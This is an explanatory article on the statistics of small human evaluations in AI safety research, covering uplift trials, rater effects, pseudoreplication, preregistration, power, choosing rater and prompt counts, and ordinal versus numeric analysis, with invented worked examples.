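# Drawing conclusions from small human evaluations in AI safety research: rank tests, multiple comparisons, rater effects and Bayesian comparison

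## What small human evaluations are and how to read their statistics

In a human evaluation of an AI system, people rather than software supply the measurements. In AI safety research, they may score a language model's answers for harmfulness, attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, attack the model to find weaknesses, or give an opinion on what it can do. These studies are often small, with three or four raters, ten trial participants, or a panel of three specialists. Developers and researchers still use them to support large claims, such as that a new training method makes models safer, or that a model gives no real help to someone building a weapon. They need statistics to work out how much of a result reflects the model and how much reflects the few particular people and prompts in the study.

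### Four forms

In the simplest form of human evaluation, raters (people who judge a model's outputs) give each item a score. An item is one thing to judge, usually a prompt together with the model's response. Raters use a rubric, a written description of what each score means, and researchers then compare average scores between models or between versions of one model.

An uplift trial measures people's performance instead. Researchers give one group access to an AI model and another group only, for example, the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in safety research as an increase in human capability that results from AI access, with particular attention to whether the increase creates risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison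 of seven AI developers, describes a trial by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. It lists no such trial for the other six developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, 77 with language models and 76 with only the internet. It found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the core tasks.

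In expert red-teaming, specialists take the attacker's role, work through a harmful scenario with the model and judge how much it helped. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 scores this help, or uplift, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Three chemistry experts took part, and one gave the model a 0.

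Surveys ask staff or outside experts what they think a model can do. When Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. (METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.)

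### Two studies of the usual size

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, present Self-MOA, a method that uses automated judges' verdicts to train small language models for safety. They compare it with training on PKU-RLHF, a much larger dataset with human labels. Most of their evidence comes from automated scoring, but they also ran a human evaluation. For each of four models, they drew 30 prompts, five from each of six safety benchmarks, and collected answers from three versions of the model: untreated, trained with Self-MOA, and trained on PKU-RLHF. Four annotators with two to three years' experience of such work scored the answers for safety and helpfulness, with only one annotator scoring each item.

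The paper's summary of this check is that Self-MOA has "7.94% better safety performance". The average safety scores behind that figure, where higher is safer, are these:

| Model | Self-MOA | PKU-RLHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 3.20 | 2.13 | +1.07 |
| Gemma-3 | 3.30 | 3.67 | −0.37 |
| Qwen | 3.83 | 3.37 | +0.46 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 3.80 | −0.13 |

Self-MOA wins on two models and loses on two. Averaged over all four, the scores are 3.50 and 3.24, which gives the 7.94%. Without Gemma-2, the averages are 3.60 and 3.61. So the only human evidence for a general safety advantage comes from 30 prompts given to one small model, with one person rating each answer.

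*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses human ratings to check its AI judges. The benchmark contains 455 pairs of an image and an innocent-sounding question, where the danger lies in the consequences of a helpful answer. In one, a user asks whether a balcony is breezy enough for a cat's litter box, and the picture shows a high-rise balcony with railings a cat could fall through. Two AI judges score every response from 0 to 2 on whether the model identified the risk, whether its advice is safe and whether it is useful. Three annotators with expertise in AI safety scored two models' responses to a random sample of 100 pairs on the same scales, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Wen and colleagues report 86.5% consistency between people and judges, and call the judges a dependable proxy.

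That seems too generous. The annotators gave 45% of GPT-5.1's responses the lowest safety score, while the AI judges gave it to 28%. On usefulness, the annotators were more lenient than the judges. Judges can agree with annotators on most individual responses and still get the failure rate badly wrong, which is the number most readers will remember.

### Why people, and why so few

AI judges are cheap, but somebody has to check them, which is one reason Wen and colleagues give for still recruiting people. Their AI judges sometimes rewarded a response for containing safety-related words, while the human annotators marked it down for burying the warning at the end of a long, cheerful answer.

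Another reason is that automated tests become less informative as models improve. Anthropic turned to its staff survey because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, scoring so near the top that the tests could no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Researchers also need human evaluations because some questions are about people. A biology benchmark measures what a model knows, but the worry is what a novice can do with the model at a laboratory bench, and the two can differ. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that language models working alone often outscored novices who had help from those same models.

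Sample sizes stay small mostly because suitable people are scarce and their time is expensive. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours for a participant who attended every one. Recruitment also loses people at each step. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the organisers invited over 7,000 people, registered more than 2,000, vetted them all by hand and ended with 527 usable red teams. Few groups can run a study that large, especially in the weeks before a model's release. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, says the human-run part may have involved fewer than ten experts and urges the company to enlist more.

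Cost only partly explains why these evaluations are small. Saha and colleagues put the work at two to five minutes an item. If an item is one prompt with its competing answers, as their instructions describe, there were 120 items, which took four to ten hours in total. Having all four annotators score everything would have taken 16 to 40 hours, which is hardly prohibitive. Habit also plays a part. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, trace the custom of collecting three to five labels per item to work on machine learning in general, not to research on evaluation.

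### An invented example

The data below are invented and small enough to check by hand. Three models, A, B and C, each answer the same 40 prompts, and five raters score every answer for harm from 1 to 5, where lower is safer. That makes 600 ratings. Each entry in the table is one rater's average score for one model over the 40 prompts.

| Rater | Model A | Model B | Model C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
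| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 2.40 | 2.10 | 2.56 | 0.30 |

All five raters gave B a lower harm score than A. They also differ a good deal in severity. Rater 4 is severe with every model and rater 3 is lenient.

### Reading the numbers

A scale like this one is ordinal. Its numbers put the answers in order, with 4 more harmful than 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging the scores treats the steps as equal. Percentages also depend on where the scale starts, and Saha and colleagues describe their scale as running from 1 to 5 in one place and from 0 to 5 in another. Subtracting one point from every score keeps the answers in the same order but changes the 7.94% advantage to 11.5%. Anthropic's red-teaming results include a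 median, the middle score when all are in order, which requires no assumption about the size of the steps.

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with a fresh sample. For n independent observations, it is their standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) divided by the square root of n. Saha and colleagues report only averages, but suppose the safety scores in one cell of their table have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is plausible on such a scale. With 30 prompts, the standard error is 1.5/√30, or about 0.27, and for the difference between two such averages it is about 0.39. On that assumption, chance could easily produce gaps as large as those for Gemma-3, Qwen and Llama, but not one as large as the gap for Gemma-2. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many observations.

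A paired comparison gives a more precise estimate from the same amount of data because it removes differences between people. In the invented example, the same five raters scored both models, so each rater's severity cancels out of that rater's difference between the models. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.158, so the standard error of the 0.3 gap is 0.158/√5, or 0.07. If a separate group of five had scored each model, differences in severity would have raised the standard error to about 0.23. Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without language models, so each served as their own comparison, while 47 with a science background each worked in only one condition.

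A 95% confidence interval is a range that, in a reasonably large sample, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Wen and colleagues' annotators scored 45% of GPT-5.1's responses as unsafe. If we treat the 100 sampled pairs as a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, we can calculate the standard error with the formula for a proportion p, √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Across many repeated studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value. This does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of being right, as people often assume. The interval also covers only sampling error, so it would not account for the three annotators being stricter than most people.

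The null hypothesis is the possibility that a test challenges, usually that there is no difference. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For the invented data, a crude test looks only at which way each rater leans. If A and B are equally harmful and the raters judge independently, each rater is equally likely to lean either way, so the chance that all five lean the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value here is slightly above that, and this test cannot produce a lower one with five raters because unanimity is the most extreme possible outcome. Tests that also use the sizes of the differences can give a different answer.

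Hong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.759 for their main outcome, which 4 of 77 people with language models and 5 of 76 people without them achieved. This means that if the models were no help, a result at least this favourable to the language-model group would occur about three times in four. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that the models were no help, because a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

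A false positive occurs when a test finds a difference that does not exist, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that does. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose B is safer, and 80% of all the raters one might recruit would score it as safer. If a researcher recruits five raters and requires all five to score B as safer, the power is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the researcher would miss the difference in about two studies out of three. Even if 90% of raters would score B as safer, the power would be only 59%.

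Recruiting more people does not always give a study enough power. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants and still reported limited power, because only nine completed the core sequence of tasks, which left few successes to compare. The usual significance threshold of 0.05 limits false positives, but in a safety study a false negative may be the more serious mistake if it leads a developer to overlook real help to an attacker.

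Every rater scored model B lower than model A, by 0.3 points on average, on a scale whose points may not be evenly spaced. Whether that is enough to call model B safer depends on whether the claim is about these five raters and 40 prompts or about raters and prompts in general.

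## Stating the claim and counting the independent observations

"Model B is safer than model A" is too vague to test. Statisticians who design drug trials make such claims precise by writing an estimand, a statement of the exact quantity the study aims to estimate. Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome), the summary measure and the intercurrent events, which are events during the trial that complicate the outcome, such as a patient stopping the drug.

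The list carries over to ratings with small changes. The treatments become exact model versions. The population becomes two populations, one of people and one of prompts. Intercurrent events include refusals, raters who quit halfway and a developer who updates the model in mid-study. Researchers should also write down what size of difference would change a decision, since a large enough study can detect differences that nobody would act on. For the invented data, the estimand could read:

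> The claim is about the average harm score of model A minus that of model B, over prompts like the study's 40 and raters with the same training as its five. A refusal scores 1. A difference below 0.2 would not change which model the developer releases.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template sentence for stating the claim of an uplift trial. It includes the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the comparison group, the period, and the point beyond which the finding needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what was studied.

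### One table of scores, several claims

The claim "These five raters found B safer on these 40 prompts" is true by inspection. The only remaining doubt is whether the raters would give the same scores, and the models the same answers, if the evaluation were repeated. "People like these would find B safer on prompts like these" is a much broader claim, because other raters or prompts might have given a different result. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and the second has the wider confidence interval.

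Subtracting B's score from A's for each rater on each prompt gives 200 differences. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 1.2. Averaging over the five raters leaves 40 differences, one per prompt. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 1.0. The p-values below come from t-tests, which compare the 0.30 gap with its standard error and allow for the number of units.

| Claim | Independent units | Standard error | p-value |
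|---|---|---|---|
| People like these, on these 40 prompts | 5 raters | 0.158/√5 = 0.071 | 0.013 |
| These five people, on prompts like these | 40 prompts | 1.0/√40 = 0.158 | 0.065 |
| People like these, on prompts like these | 5 raters and 40 prompts | about 0.173 | about 0.09 |
| No clear claim: every score counts as independent | 200 scores | 1.2/√200 = 0.085 | 0.0005 |

The third standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the first two. This slightly overstates it, because the first two contain some of the same rating noise. Mixed-effects models avoid counting that noise twice.

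So the data support the claim that similar raters would prefer B on these prompts. They are too weak to support the claim about prompts in general, for which the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.65. B's advantage varies so much from prompt to prompt that another 40 prompts might show no advantage. A standard test that treated the 200 differences as independent would give p = 0.0005.

### Pseudoreplication

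The mistake in the last row is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated ratings by the same rater, or of the same item, as independent observations. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains it with ten rats, split into two groups and tested on three consecutive days. Treating the 30 measurements as 30 rats gives p = 0.045, while the same test statistic with the correct count of ten gives p = 0.069. Measuring a rat more often improves the estimate for that rat but adds no information about other rats. Likewise, if rater 4, who is severe, scored another 40 prompts, we would learn more about rater 4 but nothing about how severe other people are.

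How much the repetition matters depends on how alike the repeated scores are. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring language models' cultural values, cites a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, the design effect:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of scores in a cluster, such as all the scores for one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the invented data, the five raters' differences on the same prompt have a correlation of about 0.62, so the design effect is 1 + 0.62 × 4, or about 3.5. For a claim about prompts in general, the 200 differences therefore provide about as much information as 57 differences that each come from a separate prompt. The formula accounts for only one kind of cluster at a time, and these data have two kinds.

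The number of independent observations also depends on the claim, so the estimand has to be defined before they are counted. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, gives the example of repeated measurements of a single mouse, which are independent observations if the question is about that mouse but pseudoreplication if it is about mice in general.

The error is common where people have looked for it. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46% of them, and another 32% gave too little information to tell. Some AI safety papers now state their unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to it as one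 unit, which reduces 195 rows of one data set to 75 units.

### Counting the rows in a published study

*Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared three chatbots' answers about blood-thinning drugs with answers written by experts. Bad advice about these drugs can lead to a clot or a serious bleed. The researchers asked each chatbot 11 common patient questions about each of five drugs, and two pharmacists who did not know the sources scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and completeness. ChatGPT-4.5 had the highest average on all three. A Friedman test, which ranks the sources within each row of data, gave a p-value of 0.0022 for a difference in accuracy somewhere among the four sources.

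Each row in the tests was one question about one drug, with four agreed scores. Five of the seven experts on the panel chose the questions, prepared the reference answers or collected the chatbots' responses. The other two, both pharmacists, scored the answers separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one score, and only that score went into the tests. Eleven questions about each of five drugs make 55 rows. Khan and colleagues do not state this number, but their averages are consistent with it. For example, Gemini's accuracy score for warfarin, 3.91, is 43 divided by 11. Although the pharmacists gave 1,320 separate scores in all, each overall test had only 55 rows.

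Even 55 is probably too high. The same 11 questions recur for every drug, and four of the drugs are closely related and have similar advice. For three of those four, the expert-written answers have exactly the same average and standard deviation for accuracy, as near-duplicate answers would. The number of independent questions is somewhere between 11 and 55.

The p-value applies to similar questions about these five drugs, as scored jointly by these two pharmacists. It does not apply to pharmacists in general, because the two agreed on joint scores and the study therefore sampled only one panel. It also does not cover new answers from the same chatbots, since each answered every question only once. Having one panel matters most for completeness, which has the smallest p-value of the three, about 0.00002. The pharmacists' original completeness scores for ChatGPT-4.5 had an agreement of only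 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another pair might well have settled on different scores. Khan and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

In *ChatGPT models provide higher‐quality but lower‐readability responses than Google Gemini*, Skaik, Omoseni and colleagues (2025) had three surgeons twice score answers to 21 questions about shoulder instability. Their methods section does not explain how they combined the scores, so a test could have had 21 rows or 126.

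### Fixing the plan before the scores arrive

Suppose A and B are equally harmful, and a researcher chooses the analysis after seeing the scores. The researcher can compare the average score, the share of answers scoring 4 or 5, or the worst score, can keep or drop refusals, and can keep all the raters or exclude an odd one. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Analyses of the same scores overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The same problem arises when an honest researcher runs only one sensible-looking analysis, if different scores would have led them to choose a different one.

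*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the researcher's choices. Its simulation tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier rule, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse.

The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect data. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the primary outcome, the test, the decision rule and the exclusions. They also give a history of the pilot work, including how many prompts they tried first. The primary outcome is the one result used to judge the claim. Researchers can still report other results, labelled as exploratory.

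The plan should also state the direction of the test. The five raters' unanimous lean towards B has a p-value of 0.0625 if a lean in either direction would have counted. If only a lean towards B counts, the p-value is 0.031, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Choosing that one-sided test after seeing which way the raters lean raises the real false-positive rate back to 0.0625. Even when chosen in advance, a one-sided test is a poor fit if the researcher would also want to know if B was more harmful.

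Exclusions are just as easy to manipulate. Dropping rater 4 as too severe would cut the gap between A and B from 0.30 to 0.25, while dropping rater 3 as too lenient would raise it to 0.35. Either exclusion could sound reasonable once the results are known. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for setting exclusion rules in advance, reporting how many people were excluded and why, and repeating the analysis with them included.

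Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, stress that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist. In a human evaluation, the model outputs may already exist even though the ratings do not. A researcher can generate and read hundreds of answers in an afternoon, then register a plan built around the prompts where B looks good. The plan should therefore fix the prompts, or the rule for drawing them, before anyone generates the answers. For studies that use language models to label data, Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released after registration. When they tried this, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on the new model. This method helps with checking an AI judge, but not with testing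 a claim about one particular model.

Researchers do not always follow the plans they register. In randomised trials, *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* found 89 unexplained departures from the plan, including 13 changes of statistical model and 12 cases of extra exclusions.

Researchers may change the planned analysis before unblinding, the moment when the analyst learns which scores belong to which model, as long as they record the date and the reason. They may need to if raters fall ill, or if nearly every score turns out to be a 1 and the planned test no longer suits the data. Hong and colleagues changed a test before unblinding in their laboratory trial. Such changes are acceptable because an analyst who cannot see which model a change favours cannot choose it for that reason. It is safer for the analyst to look only at all the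 scores pooled together, because someone who sees separate scores for "model X" and "model Y" can still pick whichever test shows a difference, even without knowing the models' names. If the analysis changes after unblinding, researchers should keep the original in the paper and present the new one beside it as exploratory.

### Setting error rates by their costs

The plan also needs a significance threshold, alpha, which is the false-positive rate that the researcher will accept. Most researchers use 0.05 out of habit, but Jerzy Neyman, a founder of hypothesis testing, thought in 1957 that the level should vary with the problem (Lakens, 2019). In a test for harm, a false positive may delay a release or prompt a needless investigation, while a false negative means that a harm is missed. Lakens and Maier (2025), in *Introduction to JustifyAlpha*, point out that the usual pairing of a 5% false-positive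 rate with 80% power implies that a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, but a false negative is surely worse when testing whether a model helps people build weapons.

Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, propose choosing the alpha that minimises the cost-weighted average of the two error rates:

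(C × α + β) / (C + 1)

C is the seriousness of a false alarm divided by the seriousness of a miss, and β is the miss rate for the smallest effect that would matter. The formula assumes that harm and no harm are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose a developer has five raters and flags a new model if enough of them score it as more harmful than the old one. As in the earlier power calculation, we assume that raters are equally likely to lean either way if the models are equally harmful, and that 80% lean the right way if the new one is worse. The last three columns give the weighted error, where lower is better.

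| Raters needed to flag | False alarm | Missed harm | False alarm 4 times worse | Equal costs | Missed harm 4 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 3% | 67% | **0.16** | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| At least 4 | 19% | 26% | 0.20 | **0.23** | 0.25 |
| At least 3 | 50% | 6% | 0.41 | 0.28 | **0.15** |

Each view of the costs picks a different rule, and only the all-five rule meets the 0.05 convention.

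*Principles and Guidelines* instead recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, because early false positives set bad precedents. That makes sense for a claim such as "this training method makes models safer", where a false positive gives false reassurance. It would be a mistake in a test for harm, because a stricter threshold makes real harm easier to miss. Lakens and Maier's standard example has 64 people in each of two groups and 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. A threshold of 0.005 would cut that power to about 50%. Which error is more dangerous depends on how the claim is worded, so researchers should settle the wording before choosing the threshold.

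The obvious objection is that nobody knows how serious each kind of error is, or how often new models really are more harmful, so a developer could choose figures that suit its release date. Mudge and colleagues answer that a fixed 0.05 also implies a weighting of the two errors, but one that is unstated and changes with the sample size. They ask whether industries should be encouraged to run environmental impact studies too small to detect anything but extreme damage. If researchers state their weighting before seeing the scores, others can at least dispute it. But no weighting makes a very small study reliable. With five raters, none of the three rules keeps both error rates below 20%.

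## Planning the ratings: how many raters and prompts, and on what scale

Researchers can lower both error rates by adding raters or prompts. The better choice depends on whether the uncertainty comes mainly from raters disagreeing about which model is safer or from the gap between the models changing from prompt to prompt.

### The variance of a difference

Assume a crossed design, in which every rater judges every item. Take one rater and one prompt, and subtract the score for model B's answer from the score for model A's. The difference is the sum of four parts:

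true average gap + rater effect + prompt effect + residual

The rater effect is the extra margin by which this rater favours B on prompts in general. The prompt effect is the extra margin by which raters in general favour B on this prompt. The residual is everything else, such as one rater's odd reaction to one answer, or a scoring mistake. A rater's overall severity cancels out of the difference. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows the same cancellation for participants in psychology experiments.

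Averaging K independent rater effects divides their variance (the square of their standard deviation) by K. Averaging over N prompts divides the variance of the prompt effects by N, and there are NK residuals. If the parts are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the gap = (rater-by-model variance)/K + (prompt-by-model variance)/N + (residual variance)/(NK)

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Suppose a developer plans a follow-up comparison of A and B on prompts of a single type and expects the three variances to be 0.015, 0.2 and 0.4. With five raters and 40 prompts, the sum is 0.003 + 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.010, so the standard error is 0.100. The table compares this design with larger ones. The last column gives the approximate power to detect a gap of 0.2, the smallest that would affect the developer's decision.

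| Raters | Prompts | Ratings per model | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.100 | 46% |
| 20 | 40 | 800 | 0.079 | 70% |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.061 | 75% |
| 12 | 167 | 2,004 | 0.051 | 97% |

With five raters, adding prompts cannot bring the standard error below √(0.015/5), or 0.055, because the first term does not shrink as N grows. With 40 prompts, the limit is √(0.2/40), or 0.071, however many raters there are. The design with 400 prompts also has less power than its standard error suggests, because most of its remaining uncertainty comes from differences between raters, which have to be estimated from only five people. A result therefore needs a larger gap to be significant.

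For a fixed number of ratings per model, T, the standard error is lowest when the number of raters, K, is about √(T × rater-by-model variance / prompt-by-model variance). With T = 2,000, K is √150, or about 12 raters. This assumes that every rating costs the same. If recruiting another chemist costs far more than writing another prompt, the developer should use fewer raters and more prompts.

The original invented study had much more varied prompts. Its three variances are roughly 0.01, 0.9 and 0.55, which give a standard error of 0.165 rather than the 0.173 approximated earlier. Using four times as many raters would have lowered the standard error only to 0.154, while using ten times as many prompts would have lowered it to 0.067.

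These variances have to come from a pilot or a similar past study, and small pilots estimate them badly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a simulated example with three AI raters, in which the estimated variance in rater severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Running the calculation over a range of plausible values is safer than trusting one, since even a large trial can lack power when its planning assumptions fail, as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did.

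### One rating per item, or many

Giving each rater different prompts is sometimes a better use of five people than a crossed design. Suppose each rater in the follow-up study scores both models' answers to a different set of 40 prompts. The study then covers 200 prompts with the same number of ratings. The variance is 0.015/5 + (0.2 + 0.4)/200 = 0.006, so the standard error falls from 0.100 to 0.077. By this reasoning, it was defensible for Saha and colleagues to have one annotator score each item, and the weakness of their study was that it used only 30 prompts per model.

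Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from professional translators, with three translators judging every document. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of those ratings, and checked how often a repeat of a study preserved the order of every pair of systems that the original had found significantly different. For a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per item and as many items as possible. They also recommend equal workloads, and strongly recommend that the same rater judge every system's output for a given input. Otherwise, a lenient rater who happens to see more of B's answers makes B look safer.

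If each item is rated only once, researchers can't tell an unusual rater from an unusual set of prompts, or measure agreement between raters. A sensible compromise is to have all raters score the same random subset of items and to divide the rest among them.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical distributions to real data, including 107,620 comments rated for toxicity and 3,057 tweets rated for offensiveness, with five ratings each. They then used these distributions to simulate human ratings and two models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B was a distorted copy, so A was better by construction. They varied the number of items and of ratings per item to see when a test would detect A's advantage. When they scored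 the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's response and the average human rating, detecting A's advantage took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. On a fixed budget, the test improved with more ratings per item, even as many as 100.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ratings in categories, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". One of its datasets was DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For each metric, the table gives the smallest total number of simulated ratings needed to reach significance on DICES, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that total.

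| Metric | Total ratings | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority vote | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of items on which A beats B | 1,000 | 20 |
| Total variation | 500 | 80 |

Total variation measures how far a model's spread of answers is from the human spread. Accuracy did best with one or two ratings per item in four of the five data sets, but the fifth, which had 12 categories, needed 100. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary for Google Research, concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. It also concludes that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well.

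The best balance between the number of items and the number of ratings per item depends on the metric, because adding items can average out some kinds of error but not others. Suppose 60% of people find a certain answer harmful, and one model correctly predicts a 60/40 split while another predicts 80/20. If a single person rates the answer, the human split in the data is either 100/0 or 0/100. The correct model then misses by 0.4 or 0.6, which averages 0.48 over many such items. The overconfident model misses by 0.2 or 0.8, which averages 0.44. The worse model therefore scores better, and adding items only makes that result look more certain. With 100 ratings per item, the correct model misses by about 0.04 and the other by about 0.20. An average difference in harm scores doesn't have this problem, because one rater's error on one item can be positive or negative, so errors on different items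 tend to cancel.

"More than ten raters per item" is therefore good advice for studying how opinion divides over an answer, or whether a minority finds it harmful, but poor advice for a developer with five experts who only wants to know which model has the lower average. These simulations are also of little use for small panels, because Homan and colleagues treat ratings of different items as independent, which is realistic only for a large crowd in which each person rates at most one item. Their calculation has no rater-by-model term, so it could not produce the floor of 0.055 for five raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, from 2026, addresses the identity of the raters. Total variation's minimum of 500 ratings, at 80 per item, also amounts to only about six conversations, far too few to cover the ways a chatbot can be unsafe.

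### Collecting the scores

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because models have recognisable phrasing and layout, and a rater who has read 20 answers from each may guess which is which. Researchers can also remove self-references and standardise the formatting. To check the blinding, they can ask raters at the end which answers they thought came from the new model, and treat it as having failed if the guesses are much better than chance.

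Each rater should also see the answers in a different random order. People get tired, and their standards shift as they see more examples. If everyone scores all of A's answers before B's, that shift looks like a difference between the models. Question order can affect AI raters too. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) asked nine language models ten questions about each social media comment in a set, then reversed the order of the questions. Four of the nine became significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For the most affected, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next rating up fell by almost half.

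An anchored scale attaches a description, and preferably an example answer, to every point. A rating of "4: gives a working method but omits a necessary step" depends less on the rater's temperament than a rating of "4: quite harmful". Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, compared two sets of ratings of the same computer-written restaurant descriptions and found that the raters who received more detailed instructions agreed more closely. Clear anchors reduce the rater and residual variances, and writing them may be cheaper than recruiting more people.

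Differences between models are also hard to detect when most ratings fall at one end of the scale. Suppose both models refuse 35 of the 40 prompts and every refusal scores 1. Even if the models differ by 1.6 points on the other five prompts, the average gap is only 1.6 × 5/40, or 0.2 points. This is called a floor effect, and the same problem at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect. A pilot with a dozen prompts would reveal the problem, and the developer could then choose harder prompts. More raters would not help, since they would all give a refusal a 1.

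### Treating ordered scores as numbers

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to average scores from an ordinal scale. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as numbers. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce false positives, missed effects and even reversed results, in which the averages rank two groups in the wrong order. In one of their examples, numeric and ordinal analyses of ratings for the same two films strongly favour opposite conclusions.

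Their alternative is an ordered-probit model. It assumes that a rater forms a continuous impression of an answer and that thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced, divide this impression into the points of the scale. The analysis compares average impressions instead of average scores. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting these models.

For a safety decision, though, the ordinal analysis can be the misleading one. Here are the harm scores of two more invented models:

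| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 2% | 1.53 |
| E | 65% | 34% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.36 |

By average score, E is safer. But in an ordered-probit model with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 that allows impressions of D and E to vary by different amounts, the average impression is about 0.5 for D and 1.3 for E, so D appears safer. This is because D's scores are so spread out that the fitted distribution puts many impressions far below the lowest threshold, all of which the scale records as 1. A developer who worries about severe harm cares about the 2% of D's answers with the worst score, and gains nothing from some of its harmless answers being extremely harmless.

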